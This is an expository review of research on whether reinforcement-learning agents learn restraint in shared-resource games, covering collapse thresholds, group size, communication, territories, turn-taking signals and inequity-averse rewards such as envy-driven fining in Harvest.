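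Within a single year, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each user who doesn't cooperate (a "defector") adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the environment collapses that year. After a collapse, both users receive a negative payoff m every year until the environment recovers, which takes 10,000 years on average.

Suppose the other user cooperates. If we ignore recovery because it is so slow, cooperation is the better reply when

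$$(1-\gamma)\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right)G < \frac{q}{2}\,(R-m)$$

q is the chance of collapse when both users defect (0.02), G is the gain from defecting for a year (2), and R is the yearly income from mutual cooperation (1). The left side is the gain from defecting if the environment survives the year. The factor 1 − γ scales it down because one year's income is a small part of a patient user's total. The right side is the added risk of collapse multiplied by the difference between earning R and earning m from then on.

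If the other user defects, the same condition applies with γD in place of R, where

$$D = \frac{qm}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

is the average income, with later years counted for less, that a user can expect when both defect in a prosperous environment. D is much lower than R because the environment will probably collapse anyway, so the cooperator has less to save.

With m = −6, the full formulas in Barfuss's notes, which include recovery, give two thresholds (the arithmetic here is not his):

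| Discount factor | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.965 | Both defect |
| About 0.965 to 0.990 | Both defect, or both cooperate |
| Above about 0.990 | Both cooperate |

At discount factors above 0.990, the users need no agreements, reputations or punishments to cooperate, provided that a collapse is severe enough. If each user loses less than about 4 a year from a collapse, mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor below 1.

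In the middle range, each user cooperates because the other does, so cooperation is a convention. Above that range, users cooperate out of ordinary self-interest, because cooperating is the better choice whatever the other user does. Neither is a norm, because the users cannot disapprove of defectors or punish them.

The formulas show which outcomes are stable, but not whether learners will reach them. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) studied learning in a version where collapse was ten times as likely and m was −5. They used equations for the average effect of learning, to avoid the noise of individual training runs, and started from 250 random pairs of strategies at each discount factor. At discount factors below 0.7, the pairs always learned to defect, and above 0.85 they always learned to cooperate. In between, the outcome depended on their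 starting strategies. These thresholds are far below 0.965 mainly because each defection does more damage in this version, so the patience needed to protect a resource depends on the resource.

Barfuss and colleagues then changed the discount factor slowly while the agents kept learning. The agents switched from defection to cooperation when it rose to about 0.83, and kept cooperating until it fell back to about 0.7. Two groups of identical agents in identical environments can therefore behave in opposite ways because of their histories. An experimenter who starts every run from random behaviour will not find out whether a group could maintain restraint it had learned under easier conditions.

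Two of their learning paths appeared to settle after about 180 steps, stayed there for more than 200 steps, and then moved to opposite outcomes. A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a group has finished learning. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) had predicted similar tipping points, beyond which cooperation sustains itself, in an earlier theoretical paper, *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*.

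These models let each agent choose between cooperating and defecting, but an agent in the commons game has to learn what restraint involves, such as which apples to leave. It could therefore fail even if its discount factor exceeds the threshold.

Perolat and colleagues compared patient and impatient agents in the commons game by mixing agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9. By the earlier calculation, a sole user with a discount factor of 0.9 should eat an isolated apple unless leaving it allows regrowth on at least twelve empty squares. They drew a Schelling diagram for this mix, and others for mixes of fast and slow agents and of agents with small and large networks (one hidden layer of 5 units, or two of 32). They put these diagrams in an appendix and drew no conclusions from them in the text. The diagrams plot returns, which would not by themselves show which agents protect the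 stock, because an impatient agent can earn more than its patient neighbours by eating the apples they leave.

### More users

Adding users to a commons increases the total harvest if each new user adds its own demand. It also leaves each user bearing a smaller share of the damage it causes. Removing agents from the commons game by tagging them eases the first problem, but it doesn't give the remaining agents a reason to harvest less.

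The collapse model isolates the second problem, because each of N users controls only 1/N of the risk. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the other numbers from the course notes, cooperation between two users is an equilibrium if each would lose about 1 a year after a collapse. For twelve users, the same calculation gives about 26. Part of the increase arises because each contributor to the fund gets back a smaller share of what it puts in when there are twelve users.

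Barfuss and colleagues found that as the number of users grows, the critical collapse impact approaches a fixed amount per user. This amount doesn't depend on how much the fund multiplies contributions, which people usually regard as the source of the dilemma. With these numbers it is 2.5 per user, so each member of a group of 100 would need to expect to lose roughly 250 a year. Patience therefore helps less as the group grows, unless a collapse would cause everyone an extremely large loss.

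This result concerns equilibria, and there is less evidence about how large groups learn. In 2025, Barfuss and colleagues wrote that little was known about cooperation in large groups of reinforcement learners. One reason is that the computation grows quickly with group size. With eight actions each, two agents have 64 possible combinations of actions at every step, and twelve have about 69 billion. Comparing one agent with twelve in the commons game doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because the two experiments used different fields. A direct test would put four, eight and twelve agents on the same field, then repeat the runs with fields enlarged in proportion to the group. If larger groups still did worse on the enlarged fields, greater total demand for the resource could not be the whole explanation.

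### Regrowth

Fast regrowth lets a stock survive more overuse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, contains a commons simple enough to show by how much. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives each player an equal share of the stock every round. A greedy player takes the whole share and a restrained one takes half. If S′ is what remains and k is the most that the environment can hold, the next stock is

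$$S' + 2S'\left(1-\frac{S'}{k}\right)$$

or k, if that is smaller. When everyone is restrained, half of a full stock remains and grows back completely. When everyone is greedy, nothing remains and the stock never returns.

The formula also gives the result for a mixed group. When the stock is small, what remains nearly triples each round, so the players must leave more than a third of it to keep it from shrinking. Restrained players leave half their shares, so the stock survives in the long run only if more than two-thirds of the players are restrained. If what remains could only double, the stock would slowly decline even if every player were restrained.

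The two-thirds threshold is the same for six players and for six hundred, because each player's share shrinks as the group grows. In the commons game, an extra agent can eat as fast as the others, so the same number of apples has to support a larger harvest. Results about group size from one kind of game may therefore not apply to the other.

Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, varied the rate of renewal directly. Their resource was the water in a treatment plant with four valves, each controlled by a learning agent that earned reward for the water it delivered. The plant started with 0.5 units of water, and each open valve let out 0.025 units per step. Water flowed in at a constant rate, which the researchers set at values from 0.1 units per step down to 0.03. Unlike the regrowth of apples,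 the inflow didn't slow as the stock fell, but the episode ended if the plant ran dry.

At an inflow of 0.1, all four valves could stay open without harm. At 0.03, four open valves would empty the plant in eight steps after delivering less than 1 unit in total, whereas careful agents could keep it running for the full 1,000 steps and deliver about 30 units.

Pretorius and colleagues measured restraint as the percentage of time that agents kept their valves closed. Under purely selfish rewards, most of the algorithms without communication learned very little restraint at any level of water inflow. When the researchers added a tenth of each connected neighbour's reward to an agent's own, agents generally held back more as water became scarcer. But in three of the seven algorithms, restraint fell markedly when inflow dropped from 0.042 to 0.03, even though the agents needed it most when water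 was scarce.

A lack of useful experience might explain that failure. Long delay can't, since greed emptied the plant almost at once. Agents that open their valves at random half the time would drain the plant in about 25 steps at the lowest inflow, but about 60 at an inflow of 0.042. In the harshest setting, the agents may seldom have experienced a plant that lasted long enough for restraint to be rewarded. If so, training them first with plentiful water and gradually reducing the inflow should help.

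Agents that could send each other messages showed less restraint at low inflows than most of the others. Pretorius and colleagues suggested that these agents were coordinating better and could take more water without exhausting the supply. Better coordination can explain this only up to a point, because at an inflow of 0.03, a plant that lasts 1,000 steps can supply valves that are open about 30% of the time on average, however well the agents coordinate. At that inflow, 80% restraint would waste water and 50% would run the plant dry early.

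### What agents see and tell one another

Agents must be able to see the stock to harvest less when it is low, but they also need a reason to leave some of it. The water agents could see exactly how much water was left, and some still learned policies that used it up.

Better information could make overuse worse, for example if users who see that a stock is nearly gone race to take the rest. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* points out that earlier studies of cooperation in changing environments assumed that players know which state the environment is in, so many theoretical models can't address this question. Barfuss and colleagues mention work in which learners came to cooperate because they perceived their environment inaccurately, so more accurate observation doesn't always lead to more restraint.

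A narrower view might explain why Wu's agents never recovered from overuse in the commons game, but testing this would require changing only the size of the view.

Connections between agents can give them information that they couldn't get by observing the stock. Pretorius and colleagues compared one algorithm with fully independent agents, three algorithms whose agents shared information with their neighbours, and three whose agents also learned to send messages. The message channels were "differentiable", which means that training can use errors in the receiver's decisions to adjust the sender's network. The sender therefore learns to produce messages that help the receiver, so these agents are not independent learners in the sense of the 2017 experiment.

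To examine the incentives, the researchers classed trained policies as "defecting" if they closed the valve less than 25% of the time and "cooperating" if they closed it more than 35% of the time. They then mixed the two kinds at an inflow of 0.055. When each agent's reward included a tenth of its neighbours' rewards, the independent algorithm had two equilibria, one with two cooperators and two defectors and one with four cooperators. The group's average payoff was highest when all four cooperated. Only the NeurComm algorithm made cooperation the better choice whatever the other agents did.

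NeurComm lost this advantage when each agent optimized only its own reward. In that setting, two other algorithms that let agents send messages, DIAL and CommNet, had equilibria where full cooperation was best for each agent and for the group. For the independent algorithm, the researchers couldn't assemble a group of four cooperators, because its agents had not learned enough restraint. Messages seem to help, but which kind helps most depends on the rewards.

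Even these results need some caution, because a policy could count as cooperative and still be unsustainable. At an inflow of 0.055, four agents with restraint just above 35% would empty the plant in about 50 steps, half the length of the test. Pretorius and colleagues also reported that some payoff estimates rested on samples so uniform that they amounted to a single observation.

In the more recent *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), each member of a network is both a user and a local pool, and a learning planner decides how to share out what each pool produces. The planner can't control what the users do with their shares. If the planner sustained the pools, its rule would be closer to a government's allocation scheme than to a norm that users enforce on each other.

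### The learning algorithm

Different learning methods can produce different outcomes from the same resource and rewards. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in a Common-Pool Resource System*, Zhu and Kirley (2019) first trained independent agents with DQN, which limits them to a fixed list of actions, and found significant shortcomings. When they switched to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which lets an agent choose any amount within a range, the agents did significantly better on both sustainability and economic goals.

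One plausible reason is that an agent with a continuous choice can try harvesting slightly less, whereas an agent with a short list of options may have to make a large cut or none. But Zhu and Kirley changed the learning method and the available actions together, so their comparison can't show which mattered. Running DDPG with its harvests rounded to DQN's options would help separate the two effects.

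Their finding that DQN did badly also contrasts with the commons-game experiments, where DQN agents sometimes recovered from overuse and PPO agents did not. Researchers therefore can't rank algorithms by how sustainable they are without saying which resource they mean.

Chance variation during learning can help too. Barfuss and colleagues report that noise was highly beneficial for learning to cooperate when noisy simulations were compared with their noise-free equations. A random change in behaviour can carry a group across the boundary between defection and cooperation, which a learner following the average update would never cross. Such a change could presumably also carry the group back, so noise should help most when cooperation is more stable than defection.

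How agents weigh good and bad surprises also matters. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* examines a Stag Hunt, an Assurance game in which a player benefits from cooperating if the other player cooperates too. Starting from an even chance of cooperating or defecting, optimistic learners ended up cooperating and pessimistic learners defecting. Neutral learners stayed at even odds, but a small shift toward either action would have led them to settle on it.

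Optimism works in a Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and optimistic agents are more willing to risk trying it. A commons resembles this game only when an agent does better by holding back if its neighbours hold back too. With twelve agents around an isolated apple and two empty squares, an agent does better by eating the apple even if everyone else would have left it, so an optimistic agent that valued the options correctly would still eat it.

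## Can agents sustain a resource by dividing it by place or by turn?

An agent that could keep the others away from an isolated apple would have a reason to spare it, because the agent would collect all the regrowth itself. Agents in a shared field lack this reason, but dividing a resource by place, so that each user has its own patch, provides it. Users can also divide a resource by time, as when boats fish on different days, but then the next boat may catch the fish that one boat spares.

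An owner doesn't need perfect control of its patch to have a reason to spare apples. By the earlier arithmetic for the commons game, an owner with a discount factor of 0.99 should spare an isolated apple with two empty squares beside it if intruders would take it less than about once in 100 steps. With four empty squares, the owner could tolerate a theft about every 35 steps.

### One agent with a beam

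Perolat and colleagues tested whether a learning agent would discover ownership by itself. They had to give one agent an advantage, so only one of the twelve could use the tagging beam. This agent learned to occupy part of the open field and tag other agents that entered. In one recorded episode, it held the lower left corner.

The researchers repeated the experiment with different random seeds and plotted how many apples each agent collected against how widely it roamed. The armed agents stayed within a smaller area than the others and collected more. They generally kept the apples in their territory healthy, while the eleven unarmed agents depleted the rest, which was most of the field.

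This is what the economics of ownership predicts, and a lone agent had already learned restraint on a small map. But a territory with one agent is also harvested less, which may be part of the reason the apples in the corner survived. Giving the armed agent a discount factor of 0.9 would help separate the two explanations, because at that value even a sole user should eat most isolated apples. If its patch then thinned out, the original agent's patience must have mattered, but if the patch stayed healthy, keeping the others away was probably enough.

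In either case, the territory protected only a small part of the resource. When all twelve agents had beams on the same field, Perolat and colleagues reported no division into twelve territories. People have had more success with territories. Perolat and colleagues cite examples from real fisheries, including lobster fisheries in Maine and Northumberland, and human players have also divided up the space in a similar game.

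### Walls and first arrivals

Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents could exclude one another when all twelve were able to tag. They built four maps with natural regions. On the first, walls enclosed each region and left a single entrance. The second had the same walls, but apples in the top left region were closer together and so regrew faster. The third added two more entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls. The first, third and fourth maps had apples in the same places, so comparing them isolates the effect of the walls.

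Inequality was higher on the two single-entrance maps, where an agent could defend a whole region by guarding one gap. With four regions and twelve agents, exclusion can make shares very unequal. If four owners split all the apples equally and the other eight agents got none, equality would be 0.33 on a scale where 1 means equal shares.

The researchers then asked whether the same agent stayed ahead. On each map, they picked the agent that had collected the most during the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its rewards afterwards. Because they chose it for its early lead, only its later rewards are evidence of a lasting advantage. On the map with four equally good regions, the agent that first learned to exclude others did well for a long time, but its advantage eventually disappeared. On the map with one rich region, the others never caught up. On the maps with several entrances or no walls,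 being first brought no lasting advantage.

Perolat and colleagues don't explain why the advantage lasted only on the unequal map. A likely reason is that on the equal map, a latecomer could catch up by taking over another region, but on the unequal map it would have to drive the leader out of the best one.

They published equality scores and individual rewards for the walled maps, but no sustainability scores. We know that easier exclusion made the agents' rewards less equal, but not whether the walls saved more apples. Three agents fighting over one enclosed region might strip it as thoroughly as twelve agents strip an open field.

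### Staying close to one's own crop

Agents may gain some of the benefits of ownership just by staying in one place. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, let agents choose between gathering a wild plant and cultivating a more rewarding one. To cultivate it, agents had to carry seeds and water and remove weeds, but any agent could eat the crop. When wild food was scarce and the discount factor was 0.999, groups of four learned to farm and moved much less.

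In groups larger than about five, "cheaters" that ate the crop without helping to grow it prevented farming from becoming established. These runs placed the agents at random at the start of each episode. When agents instead started where they had finished the previous episode, the limit on group size rose to about ten.

One possible explanation is that agents that keep their places also stay spread out, so each eats more of what it has grown. Recording who planted and who ate each crop would test this. The effect can't come from inheriting last season's crop, because every episode starts with newly placed plants. Hamon and colleagues found another way to exceed the limit. When successful agents produced copies that inherited their policies, farming spread through a population that reached the simulation's maximum of 32, even though successful cheaters could make copies too.

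### A fishery with no places to own

Dividing by place works for apples because they stay where they grow. Fish move, so a boat that spares one can't keep it in its own patch. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) studies this kind of resource with a model from fisheries economics. The model has no map, and between 2 and 64 agents draw on a single stock.

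At each step, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If the stock is s and the total effort is E, the catch is

$$H = \frac{s}{2S_{eq}}\,E$$

or the whole stock, if that is smaller. The agents share it in proportion to their efforts. The same effort catches more when fish are plentiful, so agents have a reason to keep the stock high as well as to keep it alive. The fish that remain, x = s − H, then grow to

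$$F(x) = x\,e^{\,r\left(1 - x/S_{eq}\right)}$$

The growth rate r is 1 in the main experiments. S_eq is the equilibrium stock, the level at which the population settles if nobody fishes. If S_eq is 100, then 10 remaining fish become about 25 by the next step, 50 become about 82, and 100 stay at 100.

A very small stock multiplies by almost e, or 2.72, at each step, so the fleet can take up to about 63% of the fish at every step without wiping them out. If all N agents fish at full effort, they take a fraction N/(2S_eq) of the fish. The stock survives this when S_eq is above about 0.79N, and disappears in one step when S_eq is 0.5N or less.

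Danassis and colleagues describe scarcity with a multiplier M, where S_eq = 0.79MN. At M = 1, the stock can just sustain full effort by everyone. When M is lower, agents fishing at a steady rate must keep their average effort under M to preserve the stock (this reading of M follows from their formulas). At M = 0.5, for example, they must average less than half of full effort.

Each agent learned independently with PPO and saw only its own last effort and catch, plus a shared signal in some runs. It couldn't see how many fish were left, what the other agents were doing or how many there were.

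### A signal with no meaning of its own

The signal was a counter that ran repeatedly from 1 to some number G. It started at a random value in each episode and had no connection with the fish. Danassis and colleagues compare it to the calendar, which lets shepherds graze their animals on particular days of the week.

An agent without the counter could learn to fish every second step by looking at its own last effort. But two agents with this habit would have no way to coordinate so that one fished while the other rested. The counter gives them a common reference, so either agent can learn to fish on odd values while the other learns to fish on even ones.

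The agents learned such patterns. In a group of four with a four-value counter and M = 0.5, two agents fished on values 1 and 3 and the other two on values 2 and 4. Without the signal, all four agents in a group that sustained the same fishery fished at every step, at about 40% effort. In another run, two agents with a three-value counter took turns on the first two values and both left the fishery fallow on the third.

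Danassis and colleagues counted a strategy as sustainable if the fish lasted for the full 500 steps of an episode. Compared with the same agents without a signal, a counter with one value per agent widened the range of sustainable scarcity levels by 46% on average and by up to 300%, in groups of 8 to 64. They tested M in steps of 0.1, so these percentages come from fairly few settings. The appendix to the full version of *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) gives the average episode lengths. Counting the settings up to M = 1 in which episodes averaged at least 475 steps reproduces the published percentages:

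| Agents | Sustainable settings without signal | Sustainable settings with signal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| 16 | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 32 | 1 | 4 | 300% |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| All groups | 13 | 19 | 46% |

Without the signal, groups of 32 or 64 agents sustained the fishery only at M = 1, where they hardly needed to hold back. With the signal, 32 agents also sustained it at M = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 64 agents at M = 0.9. The signal therefore made the most difference in large groups, where independent learners otherwise failed almost completely.

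Groups also caught 258% more fish on average with the signal. The largest increase, 3,306%, was for groups of eight agents at M = 0.4. These groups ran out of fish after about 11 steps without the signal but lasted 491 steps with it, so much of the gain came from fishing for longer.

The signal helped small groups much less. It did not let two agents sustain the resource at any additional setting, and at M = 0.5 they caught about 9% less with it than without it. Turn-taking was clearest with four agents at M = 0.5, but they caught 187 units with the signal and 179 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents can evidently learn to take turns even when it gains them little.

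Large groups sustained the stock but caught far less than they could have. At M = 0.9, the 32 agents caught 637 units per episode with the signal and 166 without it. By the model's equations, they would have caught about 3,800 if every agent had always fished at 62% effort.

The counter helped even when its length didn't match the size of the group. Danassis and colleagues gave 32 agents counters with 16, 23, 32, 41 and 48 values, and all of them raised the catch substantially. The longest raised it most, perhaps because it left room for rest periods. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. Agents trained with DDPG, which had outperformed DQN in Zhu and Kirley's resource model, never found a sustainable policy, with or without the counter. Danassis and colleagues suspect that PPO succeeded because it limits how much a policy can change in one update, which makes a sudden disastrous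 increase in fishing less likely.

### Taking turns without a signal

Agents might be able to work out how to take turns by watching one another. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested this with the Honey-Jar Game, in which two to ten agents race for one prize. An agent that arrives alone gets the full prize, worth 100 in their experiments. If several agents arrive together, each gets 100 divided by the size of the group, but if all the agents arrive together, none gets anything. The prize returns each episode regardless of what happened in the last, so the game tests how agents share access and has no stock to preserve.

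The researchers' ideal is "perfect alternation", in which each of n agents wins exactly once in every n consecutive episodes. Agents can win equally often without alternating. If Anna wins five episodes in a row and Ben wins the next five, their totals are equal, but Ben has had to wait through five episodes.

A companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), reports that when three or more agents learned by Q-learning, the average agent earned over 92% as much as the most successful one, yet their turns were less orderly than those of agents acting at random. With only two agents, one monopolised the prize. On a measure of alternation used in both papers, the learners did 7 to 35% worse than random agents in one paper and 34 to 74% worse in the other, so it is clearer that a gap exists than how large it is.

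Agents do not always learn to take turns, even when they have the information they need to do so. For example, two agents who know who won the previous episode could alternate by having the last winner stand aside. In *The Coordination Gap*, giving agents this information brought groups of ten from 92% below the random baseline to 10% below it on one measure, but groups of five were still 76% below it.

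The rewards may help explain why, since an agent that stands aside gets nothing in that episode and benefits only if the others let it win later. Standard Q-learning ignores rewards from later episodes, so if these agents used it, they did not count a later win as a benefit of yielding. The fishing agents, by contrast, got their next turn within the same episode. Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately used simple learners to test measures of turn-taking, and they say their claim is about measurement, not the limits of multi-agent learning.

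### Force, convention and fishing out of turn

The armed agent's territory depended on tagging the other eleven agents with its beam. They had no beams and could not claim patches of their own, and nothing suggests that they would have stayed out if the tagging had stopped. The armed agent enforced a boundary, but the group had no norm, since no other agent helped defend that boundary or held the armed agent to a similar limit. On the walled maps, every agent had the same weapon, but agents still kept regions by shutting others out.

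Equally armed agents could in principle follow a property convention, each yielding to whoever already holds a patch. Swapping the regions of two trained agents would test for this. If they followed the convention, each would defend its new region and stay out of its old one. An agent that had only learned to fight for the richest region would try to go back.

The fishing agents' pattern looks much more like a convention. The agents had equal powers and could not attack one another, and any assignment of counter values to them would have worked. Danassis and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent's effort depended on the signal, and found that it depended more where fish were scarce but the group still sustained them. They did not test a trained agent among partners with a different rota.

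Danassis and colleagues point out that turn-taking was also more equal than territory. Equality was above 0.91 in every setting they tested, but it was just as high without the signal, so the rota didn't create it. The agents were identical and none could exclude another. It is an open question whether turns would stay fair if one boat could fish ten times as hard as the rest.

A convention needs no enforcement if breaking it hurts the agent that breaks it, as when a driver who ignores a red light risks a crash. Similarly, when two agents alternate in the Honey-Jar Game, one that rushes in on the other's turn causes a tie and gets nothing. With three agents, however, one that ties with the agent whose turn it is gets 33 instead of 0, and the other agent's reward falls from 100 to 33.

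An agent also gains by fishing out of turn. Suppose 32 agents at M = 0.9 keep to a rota in which each fishes at full effort 62% of the time, with the turns spread evenly. If one of them starts fishing at every step, the model's equations imply that it will eventually catch about 58% more, while each of the others catches about 2% less. The rota sets when each agent should fish, but gives it little reason not to fish between turns. By contrast, an owner that overharvests its own territory bears most of the damage itself.

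The other boats couldn't do much about a cheat either. They saw only their own catches, so they would notice at most a slight decline and couldn't tell which boat was responsible. They could fish less to protect the stock or fish more before it ran out, but they couldn't punish the cheat without also hurting everyone else.

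## Does changing what agents are rewarded for produce restraint?

An agent that fishes out of turn keeps its extra catch and bears little of the resulting loss. Researchers can change this incentive by lowering an agent's reward when it catches more than its neighbours, or by letting the neighbours penalise it for fishing or reward it for not fishing.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents simple versions of guilt and envy and tested them in Harvest, a successor to the commons game. Agents in Harvest can fine each other.

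### Harvest and its fine

Harvest keeps the apple reward and episode length of the commons game, but it has five agents instead of twelve and the apples regrow more slowly:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

Distance here means steps along rows and columns, so each apple has 12 squares within range. The apples start out in regions linked by a few apples, so a careful harvester has to spare those few.

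Slower regrowth gives a selfish agent less reason to leave apples unpicked. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the earlier examples, all the future apples from an empty square with one apple nearby are worth 0.495 apples now, half as much as in the commons game. A sole user should spare an isolated apple if at least three empty squares depend on it. If five users share the regrowth equally, each should spare it only if at least eleven squares depend on it, which is nearly every square in range.

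The beam now fines its target instead of removing it. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, and a miss subtracts nothing. Fines therefore can't protect the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting, as time-outs did.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether Harvest poses a social dilemma by comparing ordinary agents with agents that the game prevented from gathering in areas with few apples. They plotted the returns in a Schelling diagram and found that they met their definition of a dilemma. Everyone did better if all five agents held back than if none did, but in some mixed groups an agent earned more by picking freely.

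### Envy and guilt as rewards

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike earning less than others and, usually less strongly, earning more. Their model covers games in which everyone is paid once. In Harvest, rewards arrive at different times, so two agents that eat on alternate steps get unequal rewards at every step, even though they earn the same amount over time.

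Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. If agent j receives reward r at step t, its total, or smoothed reward trace, is

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that helps set how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, for example, an agent that eats an apple every second step has a trace that moves between about 4.7 and 5.3. Every agent can see all the traces.

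With N agents, the reward that agent i learns from is

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

The α term is envy, a penalty for being behind others, and the β term is guilt, a penalty for being ahead. The guilt term above corrects a misprint in the original, which starts with the other agent's trace instead of agent i's own and so compares the other agent with itself. The version Hughes and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has the same misprint, but the Fehr–Schmidt formula they give just before it has the right order.

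Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. If one rival is ahead by 4 and the other three are level with the envious agent, envy reduces that agent's reward by (5/4) × 4 = 5, the reward for eating five apples. The penalty applies at every step, though it shrinks as the rival's lead fades. A guilty agent that is 4 ahead of one rival and level with the others loses only 0.05.

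Envy makes fining worthwhile. If the envious agent fines the rival, it loses 1 reward and falls 1 behind the other three agents, which adds 3.75 of envy, but the fine wipes out the rival's lead. The agent's total loss at that step is 4.75, compared with 5 if it doesn't fine. The saving grows in later steps because the agent loses the 1 reward only once. If the rival were ahead by only 3, fining it would not be worthwhile unless it also deterred the rival from getting ahead again. Deterrence is a selfish agent's only reason to fine anyone, and the whole group would share the benefit.

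### One envious agent among five

Hughes and colleagues trained the agents with an actor-critic method called A3C. Each agent's network produces a policy (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic). If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

Five selfish agents failed to use the apples sustainably. Five guilty agents did only slightly better on total reward, apples eaten and sustainability. Envy improved the results much more, and just one envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining agents that overharvested.

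One is enough because the fine is so large. Eating an isolated apple brings a reward of 1 and the fine is 50, so eating the apple lowers an agent's expected reward if it raises the chance of a fine by more than 2 percentage points. But an agent that faces the same risk of a fine whatever it does has no reason to leave any apples uneaten.

Timing also matters. The damage from overharvesting takes even longer to appear in Harvest than in the commons game, but a fine can arrive within a few steps of the offence, soon enough for the agent to learn the connection. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing no longer developed, presumably because agents fined their rivals for whatever the rivals were doing by then.

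Guilt should also come quickly, but Hughes and colleagues argue that it is a noisy signal in Harvest. An agent may be ahead because it has just stripped a patch or because it is standing in one full of apples, and only stripping a patch does lasting damage. The low value of β can't be the whole explanation, since guilt worked well in their other game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Cleanup groups with guilt, two of the five agents cleaned consistently. Envy didn't help in that game because punishing an agent in the apple field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

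The envious agents preserved the apples but lost a lot of reward through fines. Each successful fine lowers the group's reward by 51, so ten fines cancel out 510 extra apples. Hughes and colleagues write that "huge amounts of collective resource" went on fines, and compare this with laboratory games in which people also lose much of the gain from cooperation to punishment. The stock can therefore be in good condition while the agents that harvest it earn rather low rewards.

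### What the envious agent punishes

An envious agent's fines look more like norm enforcement than anything in the 2017 game, since the agent gives up some reward to impose them and they often follow overuse. But envy responds to a rival's earnings regardless of how the rival got them, so a skilful harvester that picks only from thick patches provokes as much envy as a greedy one with the same earnings.

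Hughes and colleagues also tested envious agents in a setting where nobody was overusing a resource. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so. In Harvest, the agents that get ahead are often the ones that overharvest, so punishing them out of envy also tends to punish overharvesting.

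It is less clear how often it does so, because total reward, apples eaten and sustainability don't show who fined whom. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why envy works, but it assumes that overusers attract more of the fines. (The appendix also swaps the letters α and β.) They give two reasons for this assumption. Agents that police others may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation, and an agent may protect the apples by keeping away from the policing agent.

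Retaliation between policing agents can't explain the result when there is only one of them. The other reason is plausible, but it would mean that the selfish agents harvest less near the envious agent because they stay away from it, not because it enforces a rule against overuse. One could test this by recording whether the selfish agents still leave isolated apples uneaten when the envious agent is out of sight, and whether they are more likely to be fined after eating an isolated apple than after eating an ordinary one beside the same agent.

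### Populations with mixed preferences

People differ in how much they care about others' earnings. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of such differences using social value orientation, an idea from social psychology. They described how a group shares its rewards by an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right)$$

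An angle represents how an agent's reward compares with the average reward of the others. It is 45° if the two are equal, and about 11° if the agent earns 10 and the others average 2. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from it. A target of 0° represents individualism, 45° a preference for equal shares, and 90° altruism, with all the reward going to the others.

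The agents played HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. Apples can regrow in a patch as long as one remains, but once agents eat the last one, which McKee and colleagues call an "endangered apple", nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. The fine is the same as in Harvest. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so an agent could not rely on having particular partners.

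In some populations, all the agents had the same target. In others, the targets varied around an average, with standard deviations from about 6° to 11°:

| Population | Average target | Total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
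| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

In the selfish populations, agents fined each other so much early in training that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop fining, but they did not learn to limit their apple harvest. One would expect this if fining lowers the reward of the agent that does it and mostly benefits others.

The altruists had by far the highest total return, but a few of them collected most of it while the rest held back. McKee and colleagues therefore preferred to compare the median agent's return, and concluded that diversity helps because this was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones.

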